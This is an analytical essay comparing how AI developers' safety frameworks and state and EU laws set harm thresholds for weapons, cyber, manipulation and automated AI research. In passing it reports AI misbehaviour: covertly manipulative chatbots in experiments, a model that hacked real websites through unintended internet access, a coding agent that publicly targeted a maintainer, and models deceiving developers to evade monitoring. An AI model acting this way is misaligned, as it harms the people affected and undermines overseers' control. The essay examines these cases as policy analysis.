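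More frequent manipulation did not reliably make the model more influential. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing people's views. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with a lower chance that people changed their minds. A company that counted manipulative sentences would therefore get a poor estimate of how much a model can influence people.

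The researchers could not ethically cause real harm, so the funds, supplements and civic organizations were fictitious, and participants risked no more than a small bonus. The experiments show whether people change their beliefs and take small actions, but these outcomes are far less serious than severe harm.

### One conversation or eight weeks

Two other 2026 studies give a better idea of how strong these effects are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems competed with skilled human persuaders to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics, prepared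 in advance and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and conversations with professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

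Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

These participants had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who used a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and let American voters use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight more weeks. In one group, the assistant covertly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

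Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. If the survey had been a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert argument would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

The covert assistant had few chances to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics. When it did raise the subject, it used a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

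The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade. Among people who had an opening to discuss basic income within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was larger, at 0.099. This result is only suggestive because the analysis was unplanned and the users' own behavior determined who was in the group.

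The two studies also give mixed evidence on Google DeepMind's claim that society can defend itself against manipulation. Users of the covert assistant were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it, and Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect such instructions from a chatbot's answers. But people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

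Protecting the weights may also do little against manipulation if the public version of a model already complies with requests for it. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization, without a jailbreak. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied. The test didn't measure whether the persuasion worked, but someone seeking a model for this purpose would have had little reason to steal one.

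### From changed opinions to severe harm

Suppose a company with ten million users in one country wants to win a vote on a basic income. If eight weeks of covert argument moves opinion by 1 point, the company gains 100,000 votes, though the confidence interval runs from a loss of 160,000 to a gain of 370,000. To gain 100,000 votes through open conversations, it would need about 476,000 users, or one in 21, to agree to one shortly before the vote. Open conversations are more persuasive, but they could easily have less influence overall if few users agreed to them.

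Even if 100,000 voters switched sides, the result might not change. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the company would reverse a defeat by 150,000 votes but not one by a million. Each successful fraud adds its own loss, whereas the same shift in opinion may or may not change the result, depending on how close the vote already was.

It is also unclear whether the result would be a harm. Many people would welcome a basic income, and a large shift in opinion can be beneficial. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than their own open conversation had on views about basic income. One can object to covert persuasion whatever its result because it bypasses people's judgment, which Akbulut and colleagues count as a harm in itself. But Google DeepMind's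 framework covers only harmful outcomes, so bypassing people's judgment doesn't count toward the threshold.

The missing step is an estimate of what people do differently after changing their minds and how much total harm those actions cause. The manipulation threshold relies on the word "reasonably" instead, since it requires only changes in belief and behavior "reasonably resulting in" the added harm.

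The link is easier to supply in finance. If a model persuaded 100,000 people to move $10,000 each into a fund that then lost a fifth of its value, they would lose $200 million. An analyst would still need evidence that people treat their savings as they treat a hypothetical sum in an experiment, and would have to subtract what they would have lost anyway. But the harm can be measured in dollars, and researchers could study every step of the calculation. There is no agreed measure of the harm from changing political opinions. Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, which would help estimate the number of attempts but not the harm from each success.

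## Anthropic: thresholds worded by domain, and none for cyber

Google DeepMind repeats one phrase about harm in its misuse thresholds, whereas Anthropic words each of its thresholds differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Baseline | Harm in view |
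|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them | None stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | The best AI models of 2023 | An event comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
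| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Plausibly commit sabotage, given its access, its capacity for subterfuge and how heavily people rely on it | None stated | Irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress | Progress without significant help from AI | Threats to international security or sudden shifts in the balance of power |

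The threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how people use a model. A model could cross it without further training if Anthropic gave it access to more sensitive systems or relied more heavily on its work. This makes sense for sabotage, which takes opportunity as well as skill. For example, a model used in customer-service chats could tamper with its successors only if it also helped to train them.

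### One filter without a number

All four thresholds concern catastrophic risk, a term that Anthropic uses "in its plain meaning". Anthropic gives existential threats and a fundamental destabilization of global systems as examples, but no figure in deaths or dollars. It covers statutory definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate compliance documents. In June, however, Anthropic (2026) recommended that new legislation use a definition in line with SB 53's, which does contain numbers.

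Using two definitions is defensible, because a court needs a figure it can apply, while a company that revises its own policy every few months can rely more on judgment. But without a figure, outsiders can't tell why one danger meets the criterion and another doesn't. Chemical weapons share their thresholds with biological ones. Yet a chemical attack does not spread from person to person, and it is hard to see how even a severe one would destabilize global systems. A cyberattack that disabled payment networks in several countries seems more likely to do so, but Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks.

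The thresholds also bind Anthropic less than they used to. Until February 2026, the company promised not to train or deploy a model without the safeguards that its capabilities required. Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own, because if it paused, less careful developers would set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, GovAI considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but fears that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

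### From helping experts to replacing them

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for advanced weapons several times. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. The February 2026 version covered models that could "significantly help" attackers produce novel weapons. In May 2026, version 3.3 changed the criterion from help to substitution.

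A model now reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to design, test and spread a new agent without having to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programs.

Anthropic said the new wording was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". A clear weakness of the old wording was that it could catch models that save experts time without enabling anyone to build a weapon that was previously out of reach, since a good research assistant significantly helps almost any scientist. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, could save even experts substantial time and combine knowledge from several fields. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is significant help.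 Whether the model could stand in for a leading specialist is a narrower question, and if Anthropic is right that expertise is the main barrier, the new wording targets that barrier.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts scarce expertise as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that path. The estimates in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, suggest where other paths might lie. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic puts the chance that a given threat actor attempts to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates that Anthropic cites, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times higher at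 both ends, as they would be if there were ten such actors.

A model that replaced a scarce specialist would mainly raise the chance that an attempt succeeds, while one that made attempts cheaper could bring in more actors. If the number of actors rose from ten to thirty, the risk would triple even if no team became more capable. A model could also solve the one problem holding a particular team back. Mowshowitz thinks a single conversation could be enough in that case, though he agrees with Anthropic that sustained use is the greater danger.

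So far, Anthropic has not let its safeguards depend entirely on whether it judges that a model has reached a threshold. The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic judged a later model, Mythos 5, to have reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and applied protections against both. The site argues that when a capability is hard to measure, companies tend to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold, and that intermediate warning levels would instead favor caution. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds work roughly this way.

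### The missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) left open whether cyber operations needed a threshold. Version 3.0 dropped the category, and no later version has restored it.

In April 2026, this led OpenAI and Anthropic to treat similar models differently. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity, so its framework required adequate safeguards before release. Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to cross. According to the technology site The Decoder, the British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could attack a network from start to finish, though the institute expected this to affect only weakly protected networks at first. GPT-5.5 reportedly did slightly better in similar simulated attacks on companies.

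Yet Anthropic restricted its model more than OpenAI did, the opposite of what a reader would have predicted from the two frameworks alone. Anthropic delayed a general release of Mythos Preview and, through a program called Project Glasswing, first gave access to organizations that could use the model for defense. OpenAI, meanwhile, released GPT-5.5. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Firefox, and in April fixed 423 security issues, a record for the company.

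Anthropic leaves cyber out, according to Mowshowitz's summary of its argument, because the risk is not catastrophic enough on its own. The world could recover even from an attack that cost tens of billions of dollars, so such an attack would not be catastrophic in the plain sense of the word. Anthropic also wants to keep the policy focused on its highest-priority risks, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

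This argument relies on the severity of single events. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the August report, Anthropic says that a 1% annual chance of an event as harmful as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. But ten cyberattacks a year that cost $20 billion each would also do $200 billion of damage, even if none of them destabilized the world. Anthropic could reply that a disaster from which civilization may not recover deserves more weight than its expected cost in dollars. That is a good reason to prioritize pandemics, but it is a weaker reason to have no cyber threshold.

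Mowshowitz calls the exclusion "odd, even now" and thinks Anthropic has to deal with cyber in practice. Anthropic only has to cover the kinds of threat named in the thresholds in its regular Risk Reports, so a report can comply with the policy without assessing how much Anthropic's models help human hackers. Restrictions like those on Mythos Preview also remain voluntary, so Anthropic could relax them for a later model without changing any threshold.

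Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed a threshold, and to rewrite a threshold or find a way around it when crossing it seems harmless. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview fits the first half of this prediction. But the original purpose of thresholds was to settle the response in advance, because a company in a hurry to release a model can usually find reasons why a rule should not apply.

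Cyber incidents have still influenced Anthropic's ratings, through the threshold for misaligned systems. In August it rated the risk from misalignment "low" instead of "very low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, its AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review of past records, begun after the events at OpenAI. The misalignment threshold can cover attacks that a model makes on its own initiative, but not attacks by people using a model.

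### Doubling the pace of progress

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated research by replacing researchers or speeding up their work, whether or not this causes harm. Anthropic does name dangers that fast progress in fields such as weapons development and robotics could bring, but they are not part of the criterion.

It can do so in two ways. The first is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. One of Anthropic's indicators for this is CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root causes of problems that arose inside the company and that its staff have already solved. According to Mowshowitz, an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research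 staff.

The second way is "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic has to observe or expect AI capabilities progressing at twice the normal rate, with automated research plausibly a substantial cause. The trend must also seem likely to speed up progress even more if it continues.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these are worth a 9-fold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

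Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve less. Even if it produced two years' worth of better algorithms in one year, a 9-fold gain, computing power would still grow only 3-fold. The combined gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half years of normal progress.

Anthropic has clarified this threshold twice since February 2026. Version 3.0 left unclear whether it referred to the rate of progress or to researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified the rate of progress. In July it addressed a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI tools have kept it constant. The pace is then double what it would have been without the tools, but nobody would observe any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might simply continue. The pace therefore has to be double both the rate Anthropic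 would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help. A pure uplift criterion would require only the first comparison.

The threshold is meant to detect the start of a process in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, but Anthropic admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In the August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic describes the most acute danger as progress equivalent to a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in computing power within a year. It calls a doubling of the pace of progress a potential early warning.

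The warning may not come very early. The threshold is two years of normal progress in one year. If normal progress is 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a 1,000-fold increase in one year is only about 3.1 years' worth. The 10-billion-fold increase is about 10.5 years' worth, which would leave a much larger margin.

Speed is still reasonable to watch because the resulting harm is too uncertain to estimate, as Google DeepMind also argues. But the criterion does not account for the strength of safeguards and institutions, and the same doubling is more dangerous when they are weak. It also provides no way to compare the danger with that from biological weapons.

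### METR's assessment and Anthropic's announcement

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research and found that the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR said that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of problems such as its sample size and framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

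The next report, in August, placed the company very close to the cut-off. The public version said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged that those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold.

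To examine the acceleration itself, METR staff then worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

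The main evidence, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

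These figures do not clearly show that the observed pace has met both parts of the comparison. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate, and the current pace is only about 1.6 times that. The same calculation gives a ratio of 2 only near the top of METR's confidence interval. The subtraction is crude and the 80% is a guess, but they show how much the result depends on the assumed pace without AI.

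There is more support for the condition about future acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

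On 10 November, in an amended securities filing before its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", allows this. That wording makes the threshold useful as a warning, since a company that waited for clear proof of a doubling might get it a year late, but it also makes the result depend heavily on private forecasts. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article based on Financial Times reporting, adds that the Future of Life Institute criticized Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself.

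At this threshold, Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, and regularly assess its models' alignment. It also aims for its internal testers to find more jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to find them. An outside reviewer must see the full version of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold.

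Mowshowitz objects that these measures address model theft, and perhaps misuse of models inside the company, but not the concentration of power, the loss of human control or the speed of progress. Anthropic's evidence for the jailbreak measure also comes from another domain. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the measure on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties for the filters that block help with biological weapons.

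## California, New York and the EU: severity set in numbers

Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind put no figure in deaths or dollars on the harms their policies are meant to prevent, but California's legislature has. In September 2025 the state enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

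- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must also arise from a single incident in which a model does at least one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and what it does is either a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Theft includes obtaining property by deception, which covers most fraud.
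- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Property can be tangible or intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count. A risk also doesn't count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The baseline for this exclusion is a world without such models, so a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers, which should limit "risk creep".

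The definition determines which risks a large developer must cover in its published framework, but it does not ban any model. The developer chooses its own capability thresholds and can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to follow them. California has set one severity cut-off for every domain but no figure for likelihood, so each developer has to decide how probable a disaster must be before the risk is "material".

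The rules for reporting incidents are less uniform. A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, but it must also report a loss of control or a theft of model weights that injures just one person. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and this materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt. (Deception in a test designed to provoke it is exempt.)

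The figure of 50 was a late change. In July 2025, an analysis for the California State Assembly gave the cut-off as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By September, another Assembly analysis gave it as 50 people killed or seriously injured, with the same $1 billion. Because the casualty figure halved in two months while the damage figure stayed the same, it looks negotiated rather than calculated from how AI systems cause harm.

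### New York's version

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition almost word for word, with the same two cut-offs, list of conduct and exclusion for shares. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it brought some key definitions into line with California's.

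The two laws differ more in enforcement. A developer in New York has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. Both require a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious physical injury. New York can fine a developer up to $3 million for each repeat violation.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate (2026). Large developers must register by then through a portal the state opened on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The American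 Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law.

The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could still replace its definition.

### The figures companies use

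OpenAI's cut-offs are far higher than California's, and xAI has changed its own twice:

| Rule | People | Money | Events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | A single incident of a listed kind |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Any that pass its other conditions |
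| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion in damages | Weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| xAI, December 2025 | As in California | As in California | As in California, among other risks |
| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | No figure | Four domains from the EU's code |

A cyberattack that killed 200 people and destroyed $10 billion of property could be catastrophic under California law without meeting OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This helps explain why OpenAI wrote its Governance Framework as a separate document.

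Any rule with one cut-off for people and another for money implies an exchange rate between them. California's cut-offs of 50 people and $1 billion imply $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. In August 2025, xAI (2025) used the same figures as the July draft of SB 53, which imply $10 million per death. If OpenAI's "thousands" and "hundreds of billions" mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, its rate is $100 million per person. None of the three defends its rate, and they may never have calculated it. California's rule also doesn't add the two kinds of harm together. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would miss both cut-offs, although it is plainly worse than one that seriously injured 51 people and destroyed no property, which would qualify.

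xAI adopted the legal definition but had no test that matched it. The December framework from xAI (2025) allowed the release of a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models lie under pressure. For cyberattacks, the company relied on its models' basic refusals, because outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional. Nobody could derive any of these release rules from the definition's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion. The June framework from xAI (2026) contains no figure in deaths or dollars.

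### Four harms under the California rule

Four invented cases show how much depends on the words around the numbers:

| Harm | Listed conduct? | Single incident? | Over a cut-off? | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a model's help, an attacker releases a pathogen that kills 500 people | Yes | Yes | Yes, by deaths | Yes |
| An attack on a power grid kills 30 people, destroys $300 million of equipment and costs businesses $4 billion in lost output | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Only if lost output is "property" | Uncertain |
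| A million frauds take $2,000 each | Only without meaningful human oversight | Probably not | $2 billion together, but $2,000 each | Probably not |
| For a year, a chatbot covertly steers ten million voters toward one party | No | No | No | No |

The pathogen is the easiest case. People may die over several months and in several countries, but one release caused every death. How closely the attacker supervised the model doesn't matter, because the condition about human oversight does not apply to weapons. "Single incident" could still be hard to apply. If the attacker used the same advice for ten releases that killed ten people each, a court would have to decide whether the incident was the model's help, with 100 deaths, or each release, with ten.

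For the power grid, the kind of damage matters more than the amount. The 30 deaths are too few to meet the law's cut-off, though 51 would have met it regardless of property loss. The destroyed equipment is property but comes to less than a third of the monetary cut-off. Most of the cost is lost output, and the law doesn't state whether a factory that stands idle for a week has lost property, tangible or intangible.

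The damage matters, though, only if the attack is of a listed kind, which depends on who directed it. A cyberattack qualifies if the attackers gave the model a goal and left it alone, but probably not if they directed each stage, even if the damage was the same. This excludes much of what people fear from AI in cyber, where a model may make human attackers faster without replacing them. So although the damage threshold is the same across domains, help to a human attacker counts for weapons but not for hacking.

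The frauds are theft by false pretense, and money is property, so whether they meet the criterion depends on what counts as a "single incident". One $2,000 fraud is 1/500,000 of the $1 billion cut-off. If a single AI agent ran all one million frauds as one campaign, a prosecutor could argue that they were one incident. That argument would be much weaker if thousands of unconnected criminals had used the same model, even though the victims would have lost the same $2 billion. An annual total would include all of those losses in either case.

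Political manipulation meets none of the rule's conditions, and lowering the cut-offs wouldn't bring it within the rule. Even if the rule required only one death or one dollar of damage, persuading voters would not be on the list of conduct. If a riot over the election result killed 60 people, there would be deaths and arguably a single incident, but still no listed conduct. The exclusion therefore comes from a decision about which harms the law covers, not from the severity figure. Legislators can reasonably leave elections to other laws, and SB 53 adds to existing duties without replacing them. But a developer can comply fully with the Californian rule without testing how well its models persuade.

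### The EU's code: named risks and no common number

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the safety rules in the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs the code must assess four systemic risks, whatever its own analysis finds, and look for others. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

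The EU code has the developer define its own risk tiers for each of the four risks, rather than setting a fixed threshold such as 50 people or $1 billion. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be above the level the current model has reached. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate", and justifies its view that the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error.

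Because the EU code lets companies define their own risk tiers, they can choose criteria that suit each harm pathway. A company could define its weapons tiers by how much uplift a model gives novices, and its manipulation tiers by how much the model changes people's beliefs. The disadvantage is that two companies can set very different tiers for the same risk, and the code provides no way to convert between them. Each developer must also judge whether its "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, and the code leaves it to the developer to decide how to weigh manipulation risks against weapons risks.

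Developers who set their own tiers can also leave a risk without any. The EU code allows other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but only for risks outside the four it specifies. Manipulation is one of the four, so the lack of manipulation tiers in OpenAI's Governance Framework is hard to reconcile with this rule.

The code does set fixed numbers for reporting serious incidents, and they vary by type of harm:

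| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. They make more sense as a measure of urgency than of severity, since a developer has twice as long to report a death as a cyber breach. A report cannot undo a death, but a quick warning may still limit the damage from stolen weights, which can spread within hours.

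Under these rules, a report on the pathogen release would be due within ten days. A report on the grid attack would be due within two days if the disruption was irreversible, and otherwise within five as a cyberattack. The frauds and the political manipulation fit the rules less well. A loss of $2,000 may not be "serious" harm to property. To save paperwork, developers may put several similar incidents in one report, but they aren't told to add up the losses when judging how serious the harm is. Manipulation would be reportable only if it infringed a law that protects fundamental rights and the developer noticed the infringement.

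### Ten incidents and eight criteria

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines whether criteria like these would detect the incidents they are meant for, by building a set of criteria and trying it on real cases. The researchers collected 27 possible criteria from AI rules and from fields with long experience of emergencies, such as public health, finance and aviation, and reduced them to eight. An assessor works through these in order, asking, for example, whether AI was a cause, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm was on a five-level scale, and whether it could spread across borders. Some events, such as help with a biological weapon or the theft of model weights, trigger escalation immediately, even if no harm has occurred.

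The steps lead to one of three outcomes: escalation to international coordination, an alert, or no international response. Gomez and colleagues applied them to ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. They also noted where each incident was caught or missed, then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

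The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role, such as an espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding tool against critical infrastructure in several countries. California's list of incidents might not cover that campaign, because people ran it. The criteria worked less well for harms that accumulate. At the peak of one incident, users of xAI's Grok generated about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images of real people per hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, while the whole pattern would rate 4 or 5. The incident led to escalation only because one of the eight criteria groups cases with a shared cause.

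Even then, the severity scale fitted badly. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the images nor a set of cases of psychological harm among chatbot users reached level 4, the level their own criterion requires, in any single category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale had no way to combine these scores. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that grouping brought both up to the required severity. The assessors seem to have judged the harm severe despite its scores on the scale, which supports the paper's criticism of severity scales but makes the success of its own criteria less convincing.

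They trace the problem to definitions. Assessors cannot score a harm that nobody has defined, so it cannot reach a cut-off. They find this gap most serious for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm, because distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity have no clear place on existing scales. Loss of control is also hard to define, but they do not single it out in the same way, and under their criteria it warrants immediate escalation. In their one example, a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work, which led to an alert.

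Gomez and colleagues also criticize SB 53 because it has no provision for adding incidents together and because most of its reporting duties begin only after confirmed harm. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what happened next. They add that the law's high cut-offs leave out moderate harms, such as a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users. European financial rules require banks to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause. The rules also set several lower cut-offs, including 100,000 affected clients and €100,000 in losses.

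For harms with no clear beginning or end, Gomez and colleagues propose that developers monitor the rate and report an abnormal rise. They cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule might require a report if the share rose to 0.1%, or about 714,000 people. The weakness of such a rule is that it treats the first 500,000 as normal. Their proposal also allows fixed limits, but someone would still have to choose those limits.

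The study covers only ten incidents, and other assessors could have judged some of them differently. It tested the researchers' own criteria rather than SB 53's, so its conclusions about SB 53 come from reading the law. Readers can check the point about adding up incidents against the law's text without a larger sample.

### The case for one number

California's legislature did not explain why it chose a single pair of figures. The closest it came was a finding that developers' reporting should be "standardized" and "objective". There is still a good case for the choice, because developers can plan for the figures in advance. A death also counts the same whether a pathogen or a blackout caused it, and nobody has to argue in each case over how bad a catastrophe must be, as they might with Anthropic's "plain meaning".

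In the pathogen release, for example, a lawyer, an engineer and a regulator would all reach the same answer from the 500 deaths, without needing a theory of how biological risk compares with other kinds.

In the other cases, lawyers would dispute the law's other terms instead of the $1 billion amount. In the grid case, they would argue about whether lost output is property and whether anyone was supervising the model. In the fraud case, they would argue about what makes a million thefts one incident. These questions may be harder to settle than the amount, because the law defines property only briefly and does not define "single incident" or "meaningful human oversight." Political manipulation raises no such dispute because the rule does not cover it.

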